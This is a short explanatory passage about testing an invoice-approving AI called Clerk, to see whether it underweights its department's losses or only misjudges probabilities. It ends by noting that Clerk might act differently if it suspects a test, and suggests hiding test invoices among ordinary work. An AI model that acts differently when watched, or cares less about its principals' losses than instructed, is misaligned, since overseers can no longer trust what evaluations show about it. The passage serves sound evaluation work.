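The gap between 5% and 30% could mean either that Clerk doesn't act on the probability it states or that it cares less about the department's losses than its instructions require. Only the second explanation is about its aims. To distinguish the two, the official can tell Clerk that exactly three of ten sealed invoices are forgeries and have it decide whether to approve or delay one drawn at random. The probability is then 30% whatever Clerk believes. If it still approves the invoice at a cost of $900, a mistaken belief is no longer a good explanation, though poor arithmetic might be. If it delays the invoice, its earlier estimates were probably at fault.

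All these comparisons could be misleading if Clerk suspects it is being tested. The official can reduce this problem by mixing test invoices into ordinary work, where Clerk has less reason to suspect a test, and comparing its choices there with what it said in the interview.
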